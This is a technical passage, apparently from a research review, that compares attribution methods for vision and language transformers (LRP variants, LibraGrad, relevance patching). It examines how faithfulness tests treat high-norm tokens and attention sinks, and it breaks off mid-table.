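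$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma\, z_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k z_{kj}^+}\, R_j ,$$

where $z^+$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise. If $z_j$ is negative, the rule strengthens the negative contributions instead. At $\gamma = 0$ this is the ε-rule without its stabilizer, and as $\gamma$ grows, the contributions that oppose the output count for less and less.

The difference matters when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose an output of 1 is the sum of 10 and −9, and it holds relevance 1:

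| Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| ε-rule | 10 | −9 |
| γ = 0.05 | 7 | −6 |
| γ = 0.25 | 3.57 | −2.57 |
| γ → ∞ | 1 | 0 |

Every row sums to 1, but under the ε-rule one unit of relevance becomes 19 units of opposing scores, and this can recur at many layers of a deep network. Achtibat and colleagues link the resulting noise to gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradient varies erratically between similar inputs. They saw this noise in vision transformers but not in language models, and suspect the difference arises because text is discrete.

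For a linear layer, however, the ε-rule's scores of 10 and −9 are exactly the leave-one-out effects, and the γ-rule moves the scores away from these values. The γ-rule can still improve the result of a perturbation test because it preserves the order within each unit and reduces the noise that would change the order further down the network. A heatmap can therefore do well in the test but poorly reflect how much a given patch matters.

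Achtibat and colleagues also used the perturbation test to choose the settings, looking for the combination of rules and parameters with the best score. They settled on γ = 0.25 for the convolution that embeds the patches, γ = 0.05 for linear layers outside attention, and the ε-rule for the projections inside attention. CP-LRP and AttnLRP ended up with the same settings, and gradient×input has nothing to tune. Achtibat and colleagues warn that other models may need other values.

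### Which change brings the gain

On ViT-B/16, about two thirds of the improvement from gradient×input to AttnLRP comes from the γ-rule (3.53 of 5.39 points). On the two Large models, the γ-rule contributes only a little over a third, and most of the gain comes from the first step, from gradient×input to CP-LRP with the ε-rule. On all three models, the last step, sending relevance through the attention weights as well as the values, adds only 0.07 to 0.20 points.

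The treatment of attention may still matter. The first step combines the constant-scale rule, the constant-attention rule and passing relevance unchanged through GELU, so the table doesn't show their separate effects. The last step compares the two attention rules only after the γ-rule has removed much of the noise. In language models, where both methods use the ε-rule throughout, AttnLRP leads by much more.

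Ali and colleagues had tested the two repairs separately in 2022, and the constant-scale rule accounted for most of the improvement in their text classifiers. Their image test offers little guidance for vision transformers because it used a graph transformer on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and divided each digit into superpixels (regions of similar pixels) instead of a grid of patches.

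Mehri and colleagues later ran an ablation on an actual vision transformer, EVA2-S. Their method, LibraGrad, makes the same two repairs and also fixes the nonlinear gates in the MLP. Combined with the attribution method FullGrad+, it scores 71.7 in their deletion test, explained below. Restoring the exact attention gradient lowers the score to 65.2, and restoring the exact LayerNorm gradient lowers it to 49.9. Restoring the exact GELU-type gate lowers it by only 0.1.

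Restoring both the attention and the LayerNorm gradients gives 61.2, which is better than restoring LayerNorm's alone. Holding the attention weights constant therefore helps by 6.5 points if the LayerNorm scale is also constant, and hurts by 11.3 if it is not. Ali and colleagues saw a weaker version of this on film reviews, where the attention rule alone lowered the score slightly. This is perhaps because relevance through queries and keys partly makes up for what the exact LayerNorm gradient destroys on the value path, but neither study tested this. The attention rule's contribution depends on how LayerNorm is treated, so a single comparison can't establish it.

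### LibraGrad's deletion scores

Mehri and colleagues tested eight model families, including the attention-free MLP-Mixer, on 1,000 images from each dataset. They removed the patches from most to least influential and averaged the model's accuracy over the removal, taking the model's original prediction as the correct label. The deletion score is 100 minus this average, so higher is better. On ImageNet with ViT-B, removing patches in random order scores 26.5, so accuracy averaged 73.5%.

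They remove a patch by deleting its token from the input and keeping the other tokens' position embeddings unchanged. They argue that painting a patch black removes nothing if the patch is already black, and adds a shape the model wasn't trained on. They also argue that a model may use a patch as a scratchpad for internal computation and can still do so when the patch is black, which bears directly on high-norm tokens.

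The table below includes scores for two ways of turning gradients into a patch map. Gradient×input uses the input tokens. FullGrad+ sums the gradient×input scores of the tokens entering every layer and adds scores for the bias terms. "Corrected" means with LibraGrad's repairs. The last column averages ViT-L, CLIP-H, DeiT3-H and four other large or small models.

| Method | ViT-B | ViT-L | CLIP-H | DeiT3-H | Average of seven |
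|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 26.5 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 25.4 |
| Gradient×input | 34.4 | 33.9 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 30.7 |
| CP-LRP | 33.3 | 33.2 | 34.4 | 56.3 | 39.8 |
| AttnLRP | 38.5 | 41.8 | 46.7 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Corrected gradient×input | 38.6 | 40.5 | 43.1 | 47.7 | 45.1 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 45.1 | 37.6 | 41.9 | 40.6 |
| Corrected FullGrad+ | 63.1 | 62.4 | 61.1 | 71.5 | 64.2 |

The repairs greatly improve FullGrad+. They clearly improve gradient×input on most of the larger models, but raise its score by only 4.2 points on ViT-B and lower it from 25.5 to 21.6 on MURA, a set of bone X-rays. Mehri and colleagues' own results therefore do not support their description of the improvement as universal. Combining layers matters at least as much as the repairs. GenAtt, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients and combines them over the layers, scores 58.2 on ViT-B without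 any repair, almost 20 points above repaired gradient×input.

They also measured completeness error, the absolute difference between the logit and the sum of the scores, on 100 images. Corrected FullGrad, which counts the input tokens and the biases but not the middle layers, has an error of 0.0 on every model, as their theorems predict. CP-LRP's average error is 216.1, against 8.3 for gradient×input, and it reaches 1,233 on EVA2-S. Although CP-LRP is designed to conserve relevance, its error is probably large because the sum covers only the inputs, while large positive and negative shares go to biases. A method whose scores are all close to zero has an error close to the logit, so gradient×input can easily have a lower error than CP-LRP. Despite its error, CP-LRP orders patches on EVA2-S much better than gradient×input does (48.0 against 32.3 in the deletion test).

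### Why the two rankings disagree

In Achtibat and colleagues' test on ViT-B/16, CP-LRP with the ε-rule scores about 3.2 times as high as gradient×input, and with the γ-rule it scores 7.6 times as high. In LibraGrad's test on ViT-B, CP-LRP scores slightly lower than gradient×input. This reversal occurs only on ViT-B and ViT-L, and CP-LRP scores higher on the other six models of the seven. But AttnLRP did best on these plain vision transformers in its own evaluation.

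A likely cause is the rule for linear layers. Mehri and colleagues do not specify an ε or γ for their LRP baselines. If they ran the baselines without the tuned γ-rule, they left out the change that more than doubled CP-LRP's score on ViT-B/16.

Even so, their figures for CP-LRP are puzzling. LibraGrad's corrected gradient×input holds the LayerNorm scale, the attention weights and the GELU gate constant. In theory this is CP-LRP with a negligible ε and the standard rule for GELU, so the two should give the same scores. But they differ by 5.3 points on ViT-B and by 8.6 in the opposite direction on DeiT3-H. Both methods use the constant-scale and constant-attention rules, so the code must differ elsewhere, perhaps in the size of ε, the treatment of GELU or the way it combines channels into a patch score. The CP-LRP figures in this comparison are therefore weak evidence about its rules, and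 those for corrected gradient×input are probably better evidence.

The order of removal also matters. The deletion score removes only the most influential patches first, whereas Achtibat and colleagues test both orders. On CLIP-H, gradient×input beats a random order when the highest scores go first (31.4 against 28.0). When the lowest scores go first, it does worse than random, with accuracy averaging 68.8% against 72.4%, where higher is better. The average of the two measures is 50.1, the same as chance. This would be expected if the size of a gradient×input score marked important patches but its sign was largely noise, because the most negative scores would then also fall on important patches, which would be removed early in the lowest-first order. On the two-sided measure, AttnLRP reaches 65.0 and corrected gradient×input 62.6.

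Finally, the two groups erased different things (pixels in one case, whole patches in the other) and measured different outputs. A logit can fall a long way before the predicted class changes, so accuracy can stay flat through much of the removal and then drop suddenly. With so many differences, the conflict does not show that either result is wrong, but a statement such as "AttnLRP is more faithful than CP-LRP on vision transformers" should specify the linear rule, the model and the test.

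### Relevance for positions

Standard LRP heatmaps keep the share of relevance that goes to a patch's pixels and drop the share that goes to its position embedding. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, proposed keeping both. Their PA-LRP applies the ε-rule to the addition, so a position embedding $P_i$ added to a patch embedding $E_i$ receives, in each channel,

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R(z_i), \qquad z_i = P_i + E_i .$$

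For models that encode position by rotating queries and keys in attention, the method collects positional relevance separately in each layer. The final map adds the positional and patch relevance, counting only positive values.

Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP on three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. When they masked the least relevant pixels first, a larger area was better, and PA-LRP raised it for the predicted class from 52.2 to 55.0 in the Base model, from 50.7 to 53.5 in Small and from 43.8 to 50.1 in Tiny. When they masked the most relevant pixels first, a smaller area was better, and PA-LRP lowered it from 10.8 to 9.9 in Base and from 10.5 to 9.1 in Small but raised it from 2.8 to 3.6 in Tiny. For the true class, it also raised the area in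 Base, from 8.0 to 9.2.

So the variant identifies unimportant parts of the input better than important ones. Part of the gain may come from discarding negative values rather than from accounting for position. In a language model, PA-LRP without its layer-by-layer, positive-only summation did worse than AttnLRP on three of four measures.

Segmentation also improved, but by less. When Bakish and colleagues turned each heatmap into an object mask, the overlap with the annotated object rose from 50.1 to 51.4 in the Base model and from 52.9 to 55.9 in Tiny. Positional relevance covered whole objects more evenly, whereas AttnLRP picked out scattered patches. This makes the maps more plausible, though not necessarily more faithful.

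The pixels in a patch of plain sky hardly distinguish it from its neighbours, so positional relevance could matter more there than in a patch showing an object. Masking pixels is a poor test of this because it leaves the position embedding in place. LibraGrad's test removes the whole token, including both the pixel information and the position embedding.

### A controlled comparison

In August 2026 the researcher who led the HiLRP work published a broader benchmark with other colleagues (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026). *Does Explainability Transfer?* compared 13 attribution methods on eight image models, from a convolutional network to transformers with linear attention, using the same 1,000 images throughout. It tested AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16, because the AttnLRP software has no attention-specific rules for the other designs.

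In one of their localization tests, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest pixel lies inside the box around the object. They consider this test lenient and prefer to measure how much of a heatmap falls within the object's exact outline, but they did not apply that measure to AttnLRP. In the box test, AttnLRP hits in 83% of images and gradient×input in 64%, while a random pixel hits in about 61%. AttnLRP is also more stable under small changes to the image, with a maximum sensitivity of 0.926 against 3.291 for gradient×input (lower is more stable). Stability alone is weak evidence of a good heatmap, however, because attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers and does not depend on the class being explained, has the best sensitivity of all (0.090) but localizes no better than gradient×input.

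SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, hits in 85% of images, slightly more than AttnLRP. In Achtibat and colleagues' perturbation test on the same architecture, it scored −0.04, no better than chance. The benchmark takes the absolute value of every heatmap before scoring it, which may explain part of the contrast, because the size of a score can be informative even when its sign is not, as with gradient×input on CLIP-H. Taking absolute values would also make a correctly negative score for an attention sink look like support for the class.

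The benchmark includes direct measures of faithfulness, but Nishankar and colleagues conclude that one of them, faithfulness correlation, hardly separates the methods. This measure changes small sets of input values and compares the change in output with the sum of the scores the heatmap gives those values. They used 20 sets per image, each with 224 values, or less than half a per cent of the image. Changes that small may barely affect the output, whatever the heatmap shows.

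Rankings of the methods also transferred poorly between models. The mean rank correlation between two models was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A method's good score on an ordinary ViT-B/16 is therefore limited evidence that it will do well on a larger model trained differently, such as DINOv2.

### High-norm patches in these tests

None of the four studies tests DINOv2, the model whose high-norm tokens researchers have studied most closely, and none scores patches separately by norm. Some of the tested models probably contain such tokens. CLIP-H and DeiT3-H belong to families in which Darcet and colleagues found them, although Mehri and colleagues used versions fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the fine-tuning may have changed the norms. Shi and colleagues found high norms in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, so the ViT-B/16 in Achtibat and colleagues' test may have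 them too.

Neither attention rule is consistently better on those two families. AttnLRP beats CP-LRP by 12.3 points on CLIP-H and loses by 15.6 on DeiT3-H. If the treatment of sinks drove the scores, the same rule should do better on both models, unless their sinks work differently.

Misplacing a few patches can change the average only slightly. Suppose a logit of 8 is the sum of separate contributions from 196 patches, about 0.04 each on average, and a high-norm patch contributes twice the average. If that patch is wrongly ranked last instead of first, its 0.08 stays in the logit throughout the removal, but every other patch is removed one step earlier, which cancels half the effect. The area under the most-relevant-first curve rises by about 0.04, and the other area falls by the same amount. If 2.4% of patches have high norms, as in DINOv2 ViT-g, misplacing all five or so narrows the gap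 between the areas by about 0.4 points. This error is easy to miss next to the 3.53 points from the γ-rule on ViT-B/16, but it is three times the 0.13 points between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. The different treatment of high-norm patches could therefore account for all of that 0.13-point difference or none of it.

High-norm tokens may matter far more than that. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, suppressing the neurons that create them lowered accuracy by almost 16 points. Erasing pixels does not reproduce that intervention because, as with Shi and colleagues' masking, a high-norm token can still form on the blank patch or on another one. Removing the patch from the sequence, as Mehri and colleagues do, still allows a high-norm token to form on another patch.

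A high-norm token may also differ in importance from the pixels under it. If those pixels contribute little of their own, as Jiang and colleagues' experiment with misleading text suggests, a pixel heatmap should give them low scores. If gradient×input gives them high scores, the perturbation test will erase dispensable background first, and gradient×input will score poorly because its heatmap is wrong. To that extent, the test can expose an error that the rules correct.

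The deletion test cannot expose the opposite error, because a rule can rank an image's patches almost perfectly and still miss what a sink does halfway through the network. Suppose a rule gives a high-norm token no relevance at layer 20 even though later layers depend on its key. The background pixels get a low score, which improves the test result, and the missing relevance goes to other tokens and then mostly to patches on the object. Erasing the object lowers the logit, as the heatmap predicts. FullGrad+ is a partial exception because it adds middle-layer scores at each token's own position, but the deletion test still compares the total with the effect of removing the whole patch from the first layer onward.

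## Relevance scores compared with measured interventions

A perturbation test uses only the order of the scores. A stricter check changes one component, reruns the network, and compares the change in output with that component's score. The component can be an input token, an attention head, or a token's vector in a middle layer. If a component's score is 4 but its measured effect is 0.1, this check shows the error, which a deletion curve can miss when hundreds of other patches are ranked well.

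Researchers usually summarize the comparison with a Pearson correlation between scores and effects. Doubling all the scores, or adding the same number to each, does not change the correlation, so, like a deletion curve, it can't test conservation. A few components with very large effects or very wrong scores can also largely determine its value.

The main studies comparing relevance scores with measured interventions use language models. Their findings apply to image patches only where patches behave like text tokens, and the results are hardest to extend to high-norm patches.

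### Removing one token from BERT

You et al. used two versions of BERT, a 12-layer language model, both fine-tuned to judge whether a film review is positive. They masked one token at a time from attention and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. For each text, they correlated these leave-one-out effects with the attribution scores. Masking removes the token from attention in every layer, so the other tokens' weights increase to make up its share. The measured effect therefore includes any influence the token has through its key.

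The table gives the average correlations and the results of deleting tokens in order of relevance. A higher deletion result is better when the least relevant tokens are deleted first, and a lower one is better when the most relevant are deleted first.

| Scores | SST: correlation | SST: least relevant first | SST: most relevant first | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: least relevant first | IMDB: most relevant first |
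|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 1.98 | 2.70 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with the leave-one-out effects much better than AttnLRP does, but deleting the most relevant tokens first lowers the output more with AttnLRP's ranking. Both results can hold because ranking tokens by their leave-one-out effects gives a mediocre deletion order. The gap between that ranking's two deletion results is 0.78 on SST, slightly below the gap for either LRP method, and 3.14 on IMDB, less than half the gap for either method.

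A method can do well on a deletion curve even when its scores don't match leave-one-out effects, because the curve removes tokens cumulatively. If a film review contains both "dull" and "boring", removing either word alone may change little because the other remains, so both leave-one-out effects are small. A method that gives both words high scores doesn't match those effects, but its deletion order removes both words early, and the logit falls quickly. An image with six high-norm patches may be similar, because if one is removed, the others can perhaps absorb the attention it drew.

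AttnLRP's advantage in deletion is also fragile. Its gap on SST is 0.83, against 0.79 for CP-LRP, and changing the attention rule in one of the 12 layers moves the gap to between 0.74 and 0.93. On IMDB, CP-LRP is ahead on every measure, although its lead in correlation is negligible. The IMDB deletion curves were computed by removing blocks of 16 tokens, while the leave-one-out effects came from single tokens, so the two measures apply to different units of text.

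CP-LRP's correlation of 0.52 is itself modest. Squared, it corresponds to about a quarter of the variation in the effects.

### Where the attention rule matters

To find which layers accounted for the difference, You and colleagues started from AttnLRP and switched some layers to the constant-attention rule. On SST, switching any one of the first four layers left the correlation at 0.22 or 0.23, while switching only layer 10 raised it to 0.32. Switching the last six layers gave 0.55, slightly more than switching all twelve.

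They conclude that most of the harm from the softmax rule occurs in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well. Switching only layer 9 raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.28, but switching only layer 11 lowered it to 0.21. The highest correlation, 0.30, came from switching the first seven, eight or nine layers and leaving the rest unchanged.

They also report flatter attention in several middle and later layers, where large but similar attention logits can make it hard to tell how much each input matters. AttnLRP is vulnerable to this problem because adding the same constant to every logit changes its relevance scores but not the attention weights.

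However, the constant-attention rule changes two things. It stops sending relevance through the softmax, and it gives the values the half of the relevance that AttnLRP sends to the attention weights. Discarding that half instead of giving it to the values would show which change produces the gain, but the ablation doesn't include this condition.

The study's only image test used the two digit-recognition networks with linear attention that differ only in the order of multiplication. You et al. set one pixel at a time to zero and compared the measured effects with the relevance scores. AttnLRP's correlation with these effects was 0.07 in one network and −0.07 in the other, while Integrated Gradients' was −0.37 in both. These networks have no softmax, so the softmax rule can't explain AttnLRP's poor result. But they reach only 85% accuracy on an easy task and are a poor stand-in for a large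 vision transformer.

### Why gradient estimates fail

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* compares the method's gradient-based estimates with exact activation patching in GPT-2 Small. The task is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue a sentence like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to" with "Anna".

The estimates were good for the outputs of most layers and for attention heads, including their queries, keys and values. They were poor for the residual stream and for the first MLP. Nanda describes three ways in which a linear estimate can break down:

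- **Saturation.** Where a softmax or GELU is nearly flat, the gradient is close to zero even if a larger change would have a large effect.
- **Interaction.** Two pieces of information may matter only together, and a first-order estimate considers each one with everything else fixed.
- **LayerNorm.** Whether a change is small depends on its size relative to the rest of the token, so replacing the whole vector is never a small change.

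Nanda expected near-perfect estimates for the residual stream close to the output, where little besides LayerNorm and a linear map remains. The estimates were poor, which he attributed to LayerNorm. He suggested treating LayerNorm's scale as fixed, which is the same as the constant-scale rule. He thought this was reasonable as long as the model does not use the normalization to compute something.

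### Relevance patching

*RelP* combines several LRP rules in a method called relevance patching. It holds the LayerNorm scale constant and passes relevance unchanged through GELU and similar functions. In models whose MLPs multiply two signals, it splits relevance equally between them. The paper also lists the constant-attention rule, but its experiments use the exact gradient for attention instead, so the results are evidence about the LayerNorm and MLP rules rather than about CP-LRP as a whole.

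The test used 100 pairs of prompts from the indirect-object task, with the two names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. The output was the difference between the two names' logits. The table gives the correlation with exact activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
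| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |

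Relevance patching does better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gains are large for the residual stream, usually large for MLP outputs, and mostly small for attention outputs, where the gradient was already accurate. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, relevance patching reaches only 0.55 to 0.62, so the good results for GPT-2 may not carry over to larger networks.

The most striking improvement is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rises from 0.006 to 0.956 before rounding. The gradient may still have been useful for some of these MLPs, because one badly misjudged layer can greatly lower a correlation. In GPT-2 Small, the improvement is especially clear at the first MLP, the layer that Nanda had singled out.

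*RelP* also tested whole sets of sparse features in Pythia-70M on subject-verb agreement. Sparse features are directions in activation space that a separately trained network extracts. It kept the features with the highest relevance scores, replaced everything else with its average value, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The selected features preserved about as much performance as those chosen by Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps, while relevance patching needs one backward pass.

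Neither experiment switches the LayerNorm and GELU rules on and off separately, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If LayerNorm causes most of the error, a model without it should have accurate gradients. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from GPT-2. They replaced each LayerNorm's standard deviation with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model between replacements. They kept the centering and the learned gain and bias. On a filtered set of general text, the loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best model with LayerNorm. The scale in these models is constant, so the exact gradient and the constant-scale rule agree.

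Baroni and colleagues ran attribution patching on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small with 480 prompts from the indirect-object task. It was no more accurate on the model without LayerNorm than on a control model fine-tuned in the same way with LayerNorm in place. The average improvement per layer was −0.026 with a standard deviation of 0.082, which is no measurable improvement. They conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities.

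In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, but with LayerNorm removed it stays between about 300 and 500. The fine-tuning loss partly penalized differences in scale between tokens, but this change also appeared in runs without that penalty. The attention sink mostly survived, with the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention falling from 55.3% to 45.3%. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that sinks can persist without massive activations.

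### Why the two results can differ

On the same task and activations of GPT-2 Small, changing the backward rules for LayerNorm and GELU greatly improves the estimate, but removing LayerNorm does not.

The rule for GELU may be responsible. At an input of −1, the exact slope of GELU is −0.08, whereas the LRP rule uses the ratio of output to input, which is 0.16. This difference in sign and size can add up over thousands of neurons. Models without LayerNorm still have GELU, and Baroni and colleagues used its exact gradient. The main evidence against this explanation is Mehri and colleagues' ablation on a vision transformer, where restoring the exact gradient of the GELU-type gate worsened the result by only 0.1 points. But that test measured the order in which to delete patches and used a different model.

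Removing LayerNorm may also move the problem to attention and GELU. Without normalization, the length of a token's vector directly affects the attention logits and the inputs to GELU. Replacing the token may then move these values further from the point where the gradient was taken. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the experiment compares two networks rather than two explanations of one network.

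The measures also differ. *RelP* reports correlations, whereas Baroni and colleagues add up absolute errors. If every estimate is half the true effect, the correlation is perfect but the absolute errors are large. Applying only the constant-scale rule to the original GPT-2 Small, and only the GELU rule to the version without LayerNorm, would help separate these explanations.

The derivation for LayerNorm remains valid in any case. It shows that the exact gradient does not capture changes along the token's direction, but it is uncertain how much of the error in a trained network this explains.

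A small geometric model in *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) helps predict when the constant-scale rule should improve an estimate. The model network only divides a vector by its length. If the old vector has length 1, the error of the constant-scale estimate equals the difference between the new vector's length and 1. If the new vector also has length 1 but points at an angle $\theta$ to the old one, the constant-scale estimate has no error, while the estimate from the exact gradient has an error of $1 - \cos\theta$. At 90 degrees this error is 1, as large as the normalized vector.

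The exact gradient can be more accurate than the constant-scale rule for small changes. If the new vector is 5% longer and points 10 degrees away from the original, the rule's error is 0.05 and the gradient's is 0.02. The rule should therefore help most when a patch replaces a whole token with a very different one of similar length, and help little or even hurt when it changes one head or neuron. The correlations for the residual stream and the attention outputs roughly follow this pattern.

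### How wrong a constant scale can be

Baroni and colleagues also directly measured the error from treating the LayerNorm scale as constant. Direct logit attribution, a common method in language-model research, estimates an attention head's contribution to an output logit, excluding its effects through later layers. It divides the head's output by the final LayerNorm's original scale, which is the constant-scale rule applied to one layer. The exact alternative subtracts the head's output from the residual stream and recomputes the scale.

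In the original GPT-2 Small, the average difference between the two was 49% of the average size of the exact effect. It was 58% in the fine-tuned control model and necessarily zero in the model without LayerNorm.

An error of this size is compatible with the high correlations for relevance patching, partly because the two studies explain different outputs. Suppose a logit is 20 and one head contributes 0.2 of it. If removing the head also reduces the scale by 0.5%, the remaining 19.8 grows to 19.9, so the true effect is 0.1 instead of 0.2. Much of this change cancels in the difference between two logits. If the difference is 3, a 0.5% change in scale moves it by only 0.015.

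Relevance maps for image classifiers usually explain one logit, as in the direct-attribution test. The constant-scale rule may therefore be less accurate for the "dog" logit than for the difference between the "dog" and "cat" logits.

### Saturated attention

Attention causes its own errors in estimated effects, which no change to LayerNorm fixes. Kramár and colleagues compared the ranks of exact and estimated effects in language models of up to 12 billion parameters, and found many queries and keys with large effects but very small estimates. Most of these cases involved a large change in attention weight, which suggests that a saturated softmax was the cause.

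Their repair recomputes the softmax exactly for the new query or key and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onward. When the key of token $j$ changes, the other weights keep their proportions to one another. For one query, the estimated change in output is then

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{\Delta A_j}{1 - A_j}\,(v_j - o)\cdot g ,$$

where $\Delta A_j$ is the exact change in the token's weight and $g$ is the gradient at the head's output. Doing this for every query and key costs less computation than two forward passes.

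For the constructed sink, which has weight 0.8 and value 0 in a head with output 0.3, the formula is exact. If the sink's weight drops to zero, the estimated change is $-0.8/0.2 \times (0 - 0.3) = 1.2$, which equals the rise caused by removing the sink. AttnLRP's score for the sink's attention logit corresponds to a rise of only 0.25, and the constant-attention rule gives no rise. In a trained network, errors would still come from the later layers, but not from saturation inside the head.

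Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation between paths can also cause components to be missed. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the estimate for the indirect path is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.1. Of the three worst cases they corrected among MLP neurons, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects. A high-norm token could produce the same pattern if a later layer cancels its large channels.

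The correction repeats the backward pass many times, each time blocking the gradient through one layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. This finds components that the ordinary estimate misses, but it discards the sign, so it is better for finding important components than for explaining whether a patch raised or lowered the logit.

### Shares for queries, keys and values

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the attribution goes through each part of attention in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. Their method holds normalization constant and uses AttnLRP's softmax rule, but lets the user set the shares for queries, keys and values. Giving everything to the values is equivalent to the constant-attention rule. By default, queries and keys each get a quarter and values get half, as in AttnLRP.

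Each setting was judged on a set of factual prompts by setting either the high-scoring parts or everything else to zero and measuring the probability of the correct answer. For input tokens, the best share of relevance for values was between 50% and 70%. For heads and neurons, it was only about 20%, and results worsened sharply above that. The same setting also shifted weight between the two paths of the model's gated MLPs, so attention alone may not explain the pattern.

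This may help explain why CP-LRP can do well in the test by You and colleagues and still leave out something important. They scored input tokens, for which the value path seems to matter more. A high-norm token in a middle layer, however, is an internal component, and later layers may depend on its key.

Jantsch and colleagues also compared their default with exact activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on the indirect-object task. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their 20 highest-ranked heads. They also agreed on the sign of every head with a real effect. Jantsch and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with all relevance going to the values, so it doesn't show how much the constant-attention rule would have reduced the agreement.

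Scores could agree well with the measured interventions without being conserved. On the factual prompts, the sum of the input scores differed from the logit by an average of 73% of the logit's size. For gradient×input, the difference was 101%, about what one would expect if its scores summed to nearly zero.

### From words to image patches

The patching results for the indirect-object task barely test massive activations. Both sentences in each pair of relevance-patching prompts begin with the same word, and these models let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token, which usually has the exceptionally large norm, therefore has the same vector in both runs. Replacing it changes nothing, and every method correctly estimates an effect of zero. The high correlations come from tokens with more ordinary norms.

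The same limitation applies to the comparison with GPT-2 without LayerNorm, where the prompts also normally share their opening word. The estimate for the first token had no error, so a smaller norm at that token could not have improved it. A smaller norm could only have helped indirectly, through other tokens' attention to the first token.

In images, where the high-norm positions vary, patching often replaces a long vector with a short one or the reverse. In Kramár and colleagues' geometric model, every correct output has length 1, but the constant-scale estimate is off by 9 when the replacement is ten times as long as the original. If the replacement is also at a right angle to the original, the exact gradient does equally badly. The high correlations for words are therefore not a reason to trust either estimate for such a replacement, though they may well carry over to ordinary patches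 of similar length.

Replacing a high-norm token with the average high-norm token from other images would avoid the difference in length. The constant-scale rule should handle this replacement better, but the experiment would measure only the effect of what is specific to the image. To measure the effect of having the token at all, one could mask it in attention from a middle layer onward. You et al. did this from the first layer in BERT, where every token can attend to every other, as in a vision transformer. Masking a patch from the first layer would be less informative, because a new high-norm token could form elsewhere.

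Such a test should also include separate results for high-norm patches. Only about six of the 256 tokens are high-norm, but a correlation over the whole image could depend almost entirely on them if their effects are large, or hardly at all if their effects are small.

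## Which effects of a high-norm patch the rules credit and which they miss

Suppose a researcher masks a high-norm background patch in attention from layer 20 onward, and the "dog" logit falls from 8 to 5. If the patch's relevance at layer 20 was only 0.05, that score greatly understates the 3-point drop. If the logit had fallen only to 7.96, the score would have been about right.

### A definition of hiding

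Let $R_j$ be the relevance of token $j$ at some layer. Let $E_j$ be the network's normal output minus its output after an intervention on that token at that layer. A rule hides the token if

$$|R_j| < a \quad\text{and}\quad |E_j| > b ,$$

where $a$ is a small threshold and $b$ a much larger one, say 1% and 10% of the logit. When both the score and the effect are small, the low score is correct. When the score is large and the effect small, the rule overstates the token.

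The gap between the thresholds allows for ordinary inaccuracy. For example, when $f = x_1 x_2 = 6$, each input has an effect of 6. A conservative method that gives each input a relevance of 3 understates both effects but doesn't hide either of them.

Whether a rule misses a token's effect also depends on the intervention used to measure that effect. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, suppressing the neurons that create the sinks lowers accuracy by almost 16 points, and adding a fixed key and value restores it. A relevance score near zero might therefore miss the effect of having a sink at all, yet accurately reflect how little the sink holds about the specific image.

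### Four effects and three methods

A high-norm token can matter in four ways:

- Other tokens read its value.
- Its key takes attention away from other patches.
- Its length makes later updates to it negligible, because LayerNorm divides the sum by a large scale.
- Certain MLP neurons and biases create it, so they share responsibility for whatever it does.

The table shows how much of each effect the three methods can credit.

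| Effect | Gradient×input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Yes at the value vector, hardly at the token: the scores cancel at the LayerNorm in between | Yes: the value gets all of the head's relevance, and the constant scale passes it on | About half: the other half goes to the attention weights |
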